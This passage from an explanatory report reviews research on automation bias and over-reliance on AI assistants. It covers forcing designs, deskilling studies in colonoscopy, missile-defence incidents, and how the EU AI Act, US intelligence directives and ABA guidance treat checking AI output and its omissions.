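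Forcing also seems to have made people reject more good advice, which is why overall accuracy hardly changed. Accuracy rose by 19 percentage points when the AI was wrong and fell by about five when it was right. At those rates, forcing would improve overall accuracy only if the tool were wrong more than about 21% of the time. If the tool were wrong 5% of the time, forcing would reduce accuracy from about 69% to 65%. Even then, forcing could be worthwhile if accepting a wrong answer did more than five times as much harm as rejecting a right one. These figures are rough, because the researchers did not test the five-point loss and people might treat a more reliable tool differently.

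People rated the forcing designs more complex than the ordinary ones. Those who liked and trusted a design more also tended to do worse when the AI was wrong. An organisation that lets its staff choose their favourite tool could end up with the one that encourages the most over-reliance. But *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), which concerns AI-assisted writing, warns that disrupting users too much can add to their mental effort and worsen their performance.

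Buçinca and colleagues also found that cognitive forcing helped people who enjoy mental effort more than those who don't. The difference was clearest on the full task, which included choosing the best replacement. When the AI was wrong, people who enjoy mental effort improved from 2% to 11%, while the others went from 3% to 6%, a change that could be due to chance. Both groups gained a similar amount on the easier task of finding the main source of carbohydrate.

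Giving their own answer first may not be enough to protect experts from over-reliance. The pathologists who estimated tumour cells before seeing an AI's estimate still gave the AI's figure nearly as much weight as their own. In the farm trial, analysts who had already stated a preference switched 60% of the time when the agent argued for the other option.

A first answer also can't reveal a document that the search missed. An analyst could list the evidence she expects to find, as in the shipyard example, but before she opens the assistant. The forcing designs use the same principle, but none of these experiments tested it on missing documents.

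### Explanations and confidence scores

Some experiments suggest that explanations of an AI's reasoning can increase over-reliance, even though they should let people see where that reasoning went wrong. People seem to take the mere presence of an explanation as a sign of competence. Buçinca and colleagues later argued that people seldom study each explanation and instead form a general impression of how competent the AI is.

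In the meal experiment, the screen listed the ingredients the AI had recognised, so people could have compared the list with the picture and noticed that something was missing, such as the rice. But with the ordinary designs, they were right on only 8% of the meals where the AI was wrong. The experiment can't show whether the explanations helped or harmed, because every design with AI included an explanation.

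An explanation is more useful when checking it takes less effort than redoing the task, as with a quotation that an analyst can quickly compare with its source.

One of the ordinary designs also displayed the AI's confidence in a suggestion when that confidence was low, but this made no significant difference. Confidence scores can only direct people to errors if they are lower for wrong answers. Suppose an assistant gives 1,000 answers, 50 of them wrong, and marks 100 as uncertain, including 30 of the wrong ones. An analyst who checks only the marked answers will find 30 errors by checking a tenth of the answers, but the other 20 will look safe. If an answer is wrong because the assistant's search missed a document, it may not be marked as uncertain, because the documents the search did find may contain no sign of the error.

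### Questioning techniques for intelligence analysts

A more direct approach is to make people argue against the AI's answer. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* appears to cite Buçinca's experiment as evidence that this works, but none of Buçinca's three forcing designs involved asking people why the AI might be wrong.

A doctoral dissertation on military cyber-intelligence compared three techniques with a control condition in an experiment with 156 participants: adversarial questioning, generating alternative scenarios, and aids for reasoning about probability. The tasks covered intercepted communications, imagery and public sources, at two levels of ambiguity. Adversarial questioning worked best, raising accuracy by 13 percentage points over the control, and it helped more when the evidence was ambiguous.

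That is a very large effect for a technique of this kind. If the four groups were equal in size, each had 39 people, and a rough 95% interval for the gain is 8 to 18 points. With three types of intelligence, that leaves about 13 people per technique for each type, too few to show reliably whether the best technique depends on the type of intelligence. The main measure, overall accuracy, also combines resisting wrong advice with accepting right advice. The result justifies repeating the experiment with working analysts, but it is weak evidence for changing how an agency trains them.

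The dissertation also describes 50 exercises in which one team attacked and another defended. Analysts working with AI detected 71% of attacks on average, compared with 46% for analysts alone and 39% for AI alone. If the analysts and the AI had detected attacks independently, and an alarm from either had counted as a detection, together they would have detected about 67%. The analysts therefore don't seem to have dropped many of their own correct alarms because of the AI.

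Intelligence agencies have long taught techniques for reducing bias, and one of the best known is Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH). The analyst lists the possible explanations, marks which evidence is inconsistent with each, and favours the explanation with the least evidence against it. Dhami et al. (2019) point out that ACH gives no guidance on how to combine new evidence with what the analyst already knew, so she may ignore how common each explanation is.

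For example, suppose 50 of 1,000 shipping companies evade sanctions, and 60% of the evaders and 10% of the honest companies switch off their ships' location signals. An analyst who finds a company with its signals off might count this as evidence against honest trade and find nothing against evasion, so ACH would favour evasion. But 30 evaders and 95 honest companies switch off their signals, so the chance that this company is an evader is only 24%.

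Karvetski and Mandel, in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, tested the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH) on 227 people, who judged the probability of two explanations in each of six cases. The evidence varied in the reliability of its source and the credibility of the information. People who used ACH gave probabilities that were no more consistent with one another than those of people who used no technique.

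The experiment did not involve AI, and consistent probabilities can still be wrong. But it suggests that an agency shouldn't assume a familiar technique will protect its analysts from an AI assistant's mistakes. If the assistant also selects the evidence for the table, ACH can only organise what its search found.

### Training, accountability and practice with errors

Training has had mixed results. It reduced only one of the two kinds of error in Skitka's flight experiments, and doctors were still susceptible to wrong suggestions after a 20-hour AI course. West Point cadets followed wrong advice less often than the public did, but Kahn and colleagues could not show that the cadets' training was the reason.

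The timing of an intervention may matter as much as its content. Buçinca and colleagues cite medical research in which interrupting doctors at the moment of decision improved diagnosis more than teaching them about bias beforehand. A short on-screen question when an analyst is about to accept an answer might therefore reduce over-reliance more than an annual course, though the advantage may fade once she gets used to dismissing the question.

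Making people answerable for their decisions should encourage checking, but it doesn't guarantee it. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, discusses drivers who relied too much on Tesla's Autopilot. In the first fatal American crash involving Autopilot, in 2016, the driver had been watching a film and had ignored several alerts to keep his hands on the wheel. US regulators later found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse by drivers apparently played a part. These drivers relied too much on Autopilot even though Americans generally hold drivers responsible for crashes and their own lives were at risk.

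When failures are rare, people have little reason to check any particular decision. An organisation could hold analysts accountable for how they reached a conclusion, for example by asking which sources they opened and what they searched for themselves. A manager can check this for every report, but may never learn whether the conclusion was right. Penalties for wrong answers did make people follow AI less often in the film-quiz experiments, but those errors were known immediately.

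Adding more warnings may not reduce over-reliance. In December 2023, Tesla recalled two million cars and added more prominent alerts through a software update. It also began suspending drivers from the steering feature if they repeatedly failed to pay attention. Drivers could ignore some of the new safety features, and regulators opened another investigation four months later.

Showing people a tool's actual errors might teach them more than a general warning. Analysts learn slowly from ordinary use, because one who fully checks 20 answers from a tool with a 2% error rate has only a 33% chance of finding any error. A drill with planted errors would give her more practice and let her organisation measure how many she catches. But knowing that a tool fails may not be enough, since Skitka's students followed an aid even though they underrated it. A drill should therefore have people practise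 finding errors as well as tell them that errors exist.

### What two missile-defence systems show about organisations

The Georgetown brief divides the causes of automation bias into three levels. Users may misunderstand what a system can do, as some Tesla drivers did. The system's design may mislead even skilled users, and an organisation's rules and training may encourage over-reliance.

Analysts need to know when an AI search tool is updated, because an update can change how the tool fails. Aviation offers a far more dangerous example. Boeing added software called MCAS to its 737 Max to help prevent stalls but did not explain the change well to pilots. When the software activated in error, the pilots did not respond as Boeing had assumed they would, and two crashes killed 346 people.

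Kahn and colleagues compare two American air and missile defence systems, the Army's Patriot and the Navy's AEGIS, to show the effect of organisations. Both can identify and fire at a target without human action, but also have modes that leave the decision to people.

The Army preferred to run the Patriot missile system automatically because it was faster, and its 2002 guidance made automatic engagement the default. Critics said the Army's training emphasised "rote drills" over judgement. In the 2003 Iraq war, Patriot was involved in three friendly-fire incidents, two of which killed three people in total in allied aircraft. In some of the incidents, the system was in a mode that required human approval, and an operator approved firing at a misidentified target. Requiring human approval therefore provided little protection when the Army had taught operators to trust the system and act quickly.

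The Navy put more weight on human judgement. Several trained sailors helped identify targets even when AEGIS could do so automatically. But in 1988 the USS Vincennes, an AEGIS ship then fighting Iranian vessels, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed nearly 300 people. The crew had reported a descending military aircraft, although AEGIS correctly showed a climbing civilian one.

The comparison shows that encouraging people to doubt a system can lead them to reject correct information, as some of Buçinca's participants may have done. It can't show which approach is safer, because the brief covers a few selected disasters and does not compare how often each system made mistakes in similar conditions. Patriot crews may also have had less time, since the Army's guidance stressed how quickly they had to respond to ballistic missiles. Some of the evidence for the Navy's attitude comes from a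 training manual written in 1991, three years after the Vincennes incident, so it may not describe what that crew had learned.

### Does regular use of AI weaken unaided skill?

Measures that encourage people to check AI only work if those people can still do the task themselves. The best-known evidence that AI may weaken this ability comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021. The AI marked possible growths on the screen, and was on or off depending on the date of the examination.

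The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before AI was introduced and the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648, a drop of six percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5). That is about a fifth of the original rate, so the often-quoted figure of 6% understates the drop.

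Budzyń and colleagues argue that a trial comparing the same doctors with and without AI could exaggerate its benefit if using AI has already made their unaided work worse. After AI was introduced, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations with it and 22.4% without it, so AI seemed to help, but 25.3% was no better than the rate before its introduction.

Other changes could explain the fall, because the study was not a randomised test of AI's effect on skill. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to see more patients from their waiting lists. Examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors were busier and may have seen a different mix of patients. The researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, but could not adjust for everything that had changed. Sánchez suggests seasonal variation as another possible explanation.

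The fall was also uneven. Among the five female doctors, the detection rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%. Among the 14 men, it fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, a drop that could be due to chance. Centres that started with high rates had the largest falls, as would happen if some of those rates had been high by chance. The average number of advanced adenomas, which are more dangerous, did not change.

Even if AI caused the fall, the doctors may not have lost any skill. They averaged more than 27 years' experience, and three months seems a short time to forget how to recognise a growth. They may have searched less carefully because they had become used to the AI's prompts. Levartovsky and Kopylov, in a letter about the study, cite an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less when AI was on, and suggest that doctors are waiting for the software's marks instead of searching systematically.

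A later trial found no lasting loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations before they used AI, while they used it and after the researchers removed it. The table gives the share of examinations in which doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

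| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's rate after AI differed significantly from its rate before, but the trial could have missed a moderate loss. For the experienced doctors, the 95% interval includes a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the one in Poland. The inexperienced doctors were still learning, so normal improvement could have hidden some harm. Three of the seven also performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

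Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Both results could be right if AI makes people less attentive while they use it regularly and the effect fades afterwards. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls another colonoscopy study, by Okumura and colleagues, "a reassuring signal". In that study, detection without AI did not decline over three years, though doctors may have been improving for other reasons.

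van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in another letter about the Polish study, object to treating every lost skill as harm. When a tool takes over part of a task, people can give more attention to other parts, such as examining areas that are hard to see. They argue that this becomes unsafe only if an institution fails to preserve the skills people need when the tool is unavailable or wrong. In their reply, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori describe their study as a source of hypotheses and call for rigorous trials to establish whether the effect is real.

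### Why lost skill matters for checking

The colonoscopy studies measured how well doctors work without AI. An analyst who always has access to AI still needs similar skills, because she has to notice when its answer is wrong. If she no longer writes her own searches, she may forget that one company can appear under several names or that the most useful record may be an invoice. She would then be less likely to think of the search that would reveal what the AI left out.

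An organisation could easily overlook a decline in an analyst's skill while its tool is working well. Suppose the tool finds 90% of the relevant documents and the analyst finds half of those it misses, so together they find 95%. If her skill declines and she finds only 40% of the missed documents, the total falls to 94%. But if unfamiliar material reduces the tool's share to 40%, more documents are left for her to find, and the same decline in her skill reduces the total from 70% to 64%.

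Pilots have faced a similar problem. In 2009, ice caused the speed readings on Air France Flight 447 to disagree, and the autopilot switched off. The crew put the aircraft into a stall and did not recover from it, while confusing alerts made it hard to understand what was happening. The Georgetown brief notes the concern that automation had left pilots with too little practice for such situations, even though it had made flying much safer overall.

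van de Sande and colleagues recommend regular practice with AI switched off and separate records of how well people work with and without it. An intelligence team could do one task in ten without its assistant, then run the assistant on the same question and compare the results. This would maintain the analysts' skills and also reveal some of what the assistant misses. If a task takes one hour with the assistant and four without it, the average would rise from 1 hour to 1.3 hours, plus the time needed for the comparison.

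## What do laws and professional standards require?

The European Union's AI Act, the directives for US intelligence analysts and the rules for American lawyers all call for people to check what an AI tool produces. They contain much less about looking for what the tool left out, and none of them sets a minimum recall.

### Automation bias in the EU AI Act

*Article 14* of the AI Act, as published by the European Commission, requires companies to design "high-risk" AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. The system must also enable them "to remain aware" of the tendency to over-rely on its output, which the Act calls automation bias.

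Laux and Ruschemeier (*Automation Bias in the AI Act*, 2025) believe that the AI Act is the first EU law to name a cognitive bias. They found nothing in its history to explain why automation bias is the only one it names.

Article 14 binds the provider, the company that develops the system. The deployer, the organisation that uses it, has a separate duty under Article 26 to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Article 26 doesn't mention automation bias, but Laux and Ruschemeier argue that deployers must still make their staff aware of it, because deployers control some of its causes, such as workload. Their reading of the Act is plausible but not settled law.

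Under the EU AI Act, a system can count as high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of one, covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I, or if it has a use listed in Annex III, which covers areas such as education, asylum and criminal proceedings. An assistant that helps officials assess asylum claims therefore falls under Annex III. Assistants that summarise market research will usually fall outside both annexes. The Act exempts systems used exclusively for national security, so it does not protect most intelligence analysts from over-reliance.

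None of these duties applies yet. The EU's 2026 Omnibus law postponed them, and *Article 14* now takes effect on 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and on 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems.

Some Annex III systems will be exempt from the duty. A provider can decide for itself, before launch, that its system poses no significant risk, for example because the system is not meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review. Laux and Ruschemeier object that people can over-rely on a system that is only meant to support them. They suggest that providers should have to check their safeguards against automation bias before claiming the exemption.

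### Is awareness enough?

People who know about automation bias can still show it, as some of Skitka's students did after training about it. Laux and Ruschemeier see a considerable risk that providers will treat Article 14 of the EU AI Act as a duty to notify users, which they could meet with a paragraph in the manual.

Providers might also overcorrect and encourage users to doubt everything. This would protect human control, but a person wrongly refused a loan is harmed just as much when an official rejects good advice as when the official accepts bad advice.

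Automation bias is also hard to prove in a single case. Suppose officials wrongly refuse 10% of eligible applicants when they work alone, and 30% when an AI wrongly recommends refusal. Of every 30 wrong refusals that follow bad advice, about ten would have happened anyway. A court can't tell from one applicant's file whether her refusal was one of those ten. Re-enacting the decisions as an experiment would usually cost too much, so Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on expert witnesses, who could examine records such as how long an official spent on each decision.

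Sometimes nobody can say what the unbiased decision would have been. Laux and Ruschemeier discuss a hiring system whose provider promises that no group's selection rate will fall below 80% of the highest group's rate. The system picks three of ten women and four of ten men for interview, so the women's rate is 75% of the men's. A manager who accepts this list may have over-relied on the system, or she may have reasonably decided that a difference of one candidate doesn't show unfairness.

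The best reply to these criticisms is that Article 14 requires oversight to be effective, so a warning that changes nothing would not satisfy it. On this reading, which Laux and Ruschemeier support, providers must take measures that make automation bias less likely. For example, a provider could hide the AI's recommendation until the official has entered her own.

A regulator could test the screen's design instead of trying to reconstruct one person's thinking. If officials accepted 60 of 100 planted errors with the old screen and a similar group accepted 40 of 100 with the new one, the acceptance rate would be 20 percentage points lower, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 6 to 34 points. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes a range of possible tests, from simple checklists to expensive experiments of this kind. Checklists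 are cheaper but can show only that a safeguard exists.

Laux and Ruschemeier want the technical standards that will accompany the Act to refer to the current state of research, so that providers have to keep up with it. That would help, although researchers have not yet found a design that reliably protects experts from automation bias.

The Act does prescribe one specific safeguard. At least two competent people must separately verify a match from certain biometric identification systems before a deployer acts on it. Working in pairs did not clearly help Skitka's students, but separate checks should work better if the second person doesn't know what the first decided. EU or national law can waive the requirement for police, migration, border and asylum work where it considers two checks disproportionate.

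EU data-protection law addresses how much people rely on a system more directly. It restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. In a case about the German credit-scoring company SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that a score can itself count as such a decision if the lender's final choice depends decisively on it, even when a person has the formal power to decide. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that an organisation could comply with the AI Act's oversight rules and still be making automated decisions under data-protection law.

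### US intelligence standards

The standards for American intelligence analysts long predate chatbots. The Belfer Center (2024) traces them to a 2004 law that required finished intelligence to draw on all available sources. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, set out the standards in Intelligence Community Directive (ICD) 203.

ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), the current version, does not mention AI, but several of its requirements matter when a tool has chosen the sources. Analysts should draw on all relevant information available and identify critical gaps. They must consider contrary information and use techniques that reveal and reduce bias. In their reports, they should describe the methods behind their judgements and explain how gaps in knowledge affect those judgements.

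Suppose an assistant selects 20 of 40,000 reports, and all 20 suggest that a shipping company is evading sanctions. An analyst who read only those 20 would have trouble claiming that she had used all relevant information or considered contrary evidence. But ICD 203 doesn't tell her how to test the assistant's selection. Its passage on gaps tells analysts to work with collectors to obtain missing information, which would not help if the tool had ranked a relevant report in the archive too low.

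Under ODNI's companion directive ICD 206, *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, analysts must cite a source whenever a specific judgement depends on it, and should cite the most original suitable version. They should therefore cite a report itself instead of an AI assistant's summary, and this gives them a reason to open the report.

ICD 206 does much less to reveal what the analyst never saw. It encourages a short statement on the strengths and weaknesses of the sources as a whole, but analysts should avoid exhaustive lists and may not add references solely to show how widely they searched. These limits keep reports readable, but a minister who reads five good citations can't tell whether the analyst chose them from ten reports or 40,000.

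### Newer rules on AI in intelligence work

In December 2024, ODNI issued new rules for citing public and commercial information and generative AI, Federal News Network reported. According to Pangea Research, the rules treat an AI tool as a source and require enough detail for a reader to judge its contribution. An analyst who used a chatbot to summarise news reports would need to record the model's version, the prompt and any system-level instructions, because the output can depend on them. A reader could then repeat the request, but would not necessarily learn which articles the chatbot had ignored.

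ODNI followed with a directive specifically on AI, ICD 505, in January 2025. *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) holds staff accountable for analysis that uses AI and requires that they be able to challenge or reject the AI's findings. Agencies must audit their AI systems periodically and, where relevant, design them so that analysts can follow ICDs 203 and 206. Most of the directive does not apply to free public tools that an agency uses unmodified and on the same terms as everyone else.

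Under ICD 505, agencies must also tell recipients when AI has produced or "substantially influenced" the data they receive, unless secrecy or operational needs prevent it. This requirement clearly covers a summary written by AI. It is less clear whether the requirement covers 20 reports that an AI system selected but did not write or change, even though the selection may have determined the conclusion.

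ICD 505's section on risk management now has an uncertain basis. It relies on a memorandum that President Biden signed in October 2024. In June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) replaced that memorandum and, according to ExecutiveGov, its associated guidance. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* explains that NSPM-11 also orders new policy on governing AI in national security systems. The duties under ICDs 203 and 206 do not depend on the Biden memorandum.

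Analysts are still working out how to apply these standards. The Cipher Brief's *AI Is Speeding Up Intelligence, But Not the System Around It* reports that analysts are experimenting with ways to evaluate, validate and cite findings made with AI, according to the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis. Its list of open questions includes how much confidence machine-generated findings deserve.

### Pfaff's case for new analytic methods

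Debora Pfaff, who teaches at the US National Intelligence University, argues in a June 2026 article in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence* that the existing standards are not enough. She says that earlier technology mostly changed the information analysts received, while people did the reasoning, but that generative AI takes part in the reasoning because it can suggest hypotheses, combine evidence and frame a problem before the analyst has formed a view.

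Pfaff worries that analysts will give too much weight to confident, well-structured text, especially under time pressure, and that AI will push them towards mainstream interpretations. She also expects junior analysts to learn less if they have fewer discussions with their mentors. She makes five recommendations:

1. Require analysts to separate AI contributions from human ones and describe the prompts they used.
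2. Reinforce methods that keep human thinking central, such as dissent, devil's advocacy and structured techniques.
3. Use several AI models together with human judgement, so that analysts don't all reach the same conclusions.
4. Train analysts in the limits of AI, including its false statements and overconfidence.
5. Create audit logs, validation steps and reviews of cases in which AI contributed to a mistake.

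The article gives Pfaff's view and presents no experiment. Its central claim fits the farm trial, where the AI agent most clearly influenced the choice of methods. But the trial also suggests that analysts would find it hard to follow her first recommendation from memory, since few credited the agent with arguments it had made. Automatic logs would be more reliable, particularly if they recorded the documents the search returned as well as what the analyst typed.

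Using several models may help less than Pfaff hopes, because different models often make the same mistakes. Training and structured techniques have had mixed results. Her recommendations are therefore worth testing with some teams before an agency imposes them on all.

### Lawyers' duty to verify

The main guidance on generative AI for American lawyers is Formal Opinion 512, which the American Bar Association (ABA) issued in July 2024. The opinion is advisory, because each state sets its own rules for lawyers. It applies existing duties, such as competence and honesty towards courts, to generative AI. How much a lawyer must verify depends on the tool and the task.

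The opinion gives the example of a lawyer who uses AI to summarise many long contracts. She doesn't need to read every contract if she has already tested the tool on a smaller set, by reading those contracts and comparing them with the summaries. This test can reveal omissions as well as false statements, because she has read the full contracts. It works only if the test contracts resemble the rest, and it can't reveal a contract that nobody gave to the tool.

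Lawyers must correct errors in AI output before filing anything in court, and the opinion explicitly counts a failure to mention controlling legal authority as an error. A lawyer therefore has to check both that every cited case exists and that the tool hasn't missed a decision that binds the court. The ABA's separate rule on disclosing adverse decisions covers only those the lawyer knows about, so a lawyer who misses one through a poor search could breach her duty of competence without breaching that rule.

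Courts have mostly focused on what appears in a filing. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies, after a reasonable inquiry, that its legal arguments have a proper basis. After lawyers began citing invented cases, some judges issued additional orders. In 2023, for example, Brantley Starr, a federal judge in Texas, required lawyers to certify that a person had checked any AI-drafted text against print reporters or traditional legal databases. Such a check would expose an invented case but might not reveal that the AI had left out a relevant one.

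### Checking what a tool produced and what it left out

| Rule | What the tool produced | What the tool left out |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Overseers must be able to interpret and reject it | Covered only indirectly, through understanding the system's limits |
| ICD 203 | Evidence and sound reasoning should support each judgement | Analysts should use all relevant information and must consider contrary information, but no test of the search |
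| ICD 206 | Analysts must cite the sources their judgements depend on | No check required |
| ICD 505 | Staff must be able to challenge it | Periodic audits could cover it, but the directive does not require them to measure omissions |
| ABA Opinion 512 | Lawyers must verify it to a degree that suits the tool and task | Lawyers must add any missing controlling authority before filing |

ICD 203 imposes the broadest duty to consider missing evidence, but an analyst could wrongly believe that she had met it, much as the lawyers in the STAIRS experiment overestimated how much their searches had found. Opinion 512 imposes a narrower duty that is easier to enforce, because an opposing lawyer or a judge can find the missing case. The guidance for systematic reviews comes closer to requiring a measurement. Reviewers must be able to show that AI has not compromised the rigour of their work, but they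 decide how much recall is enough.
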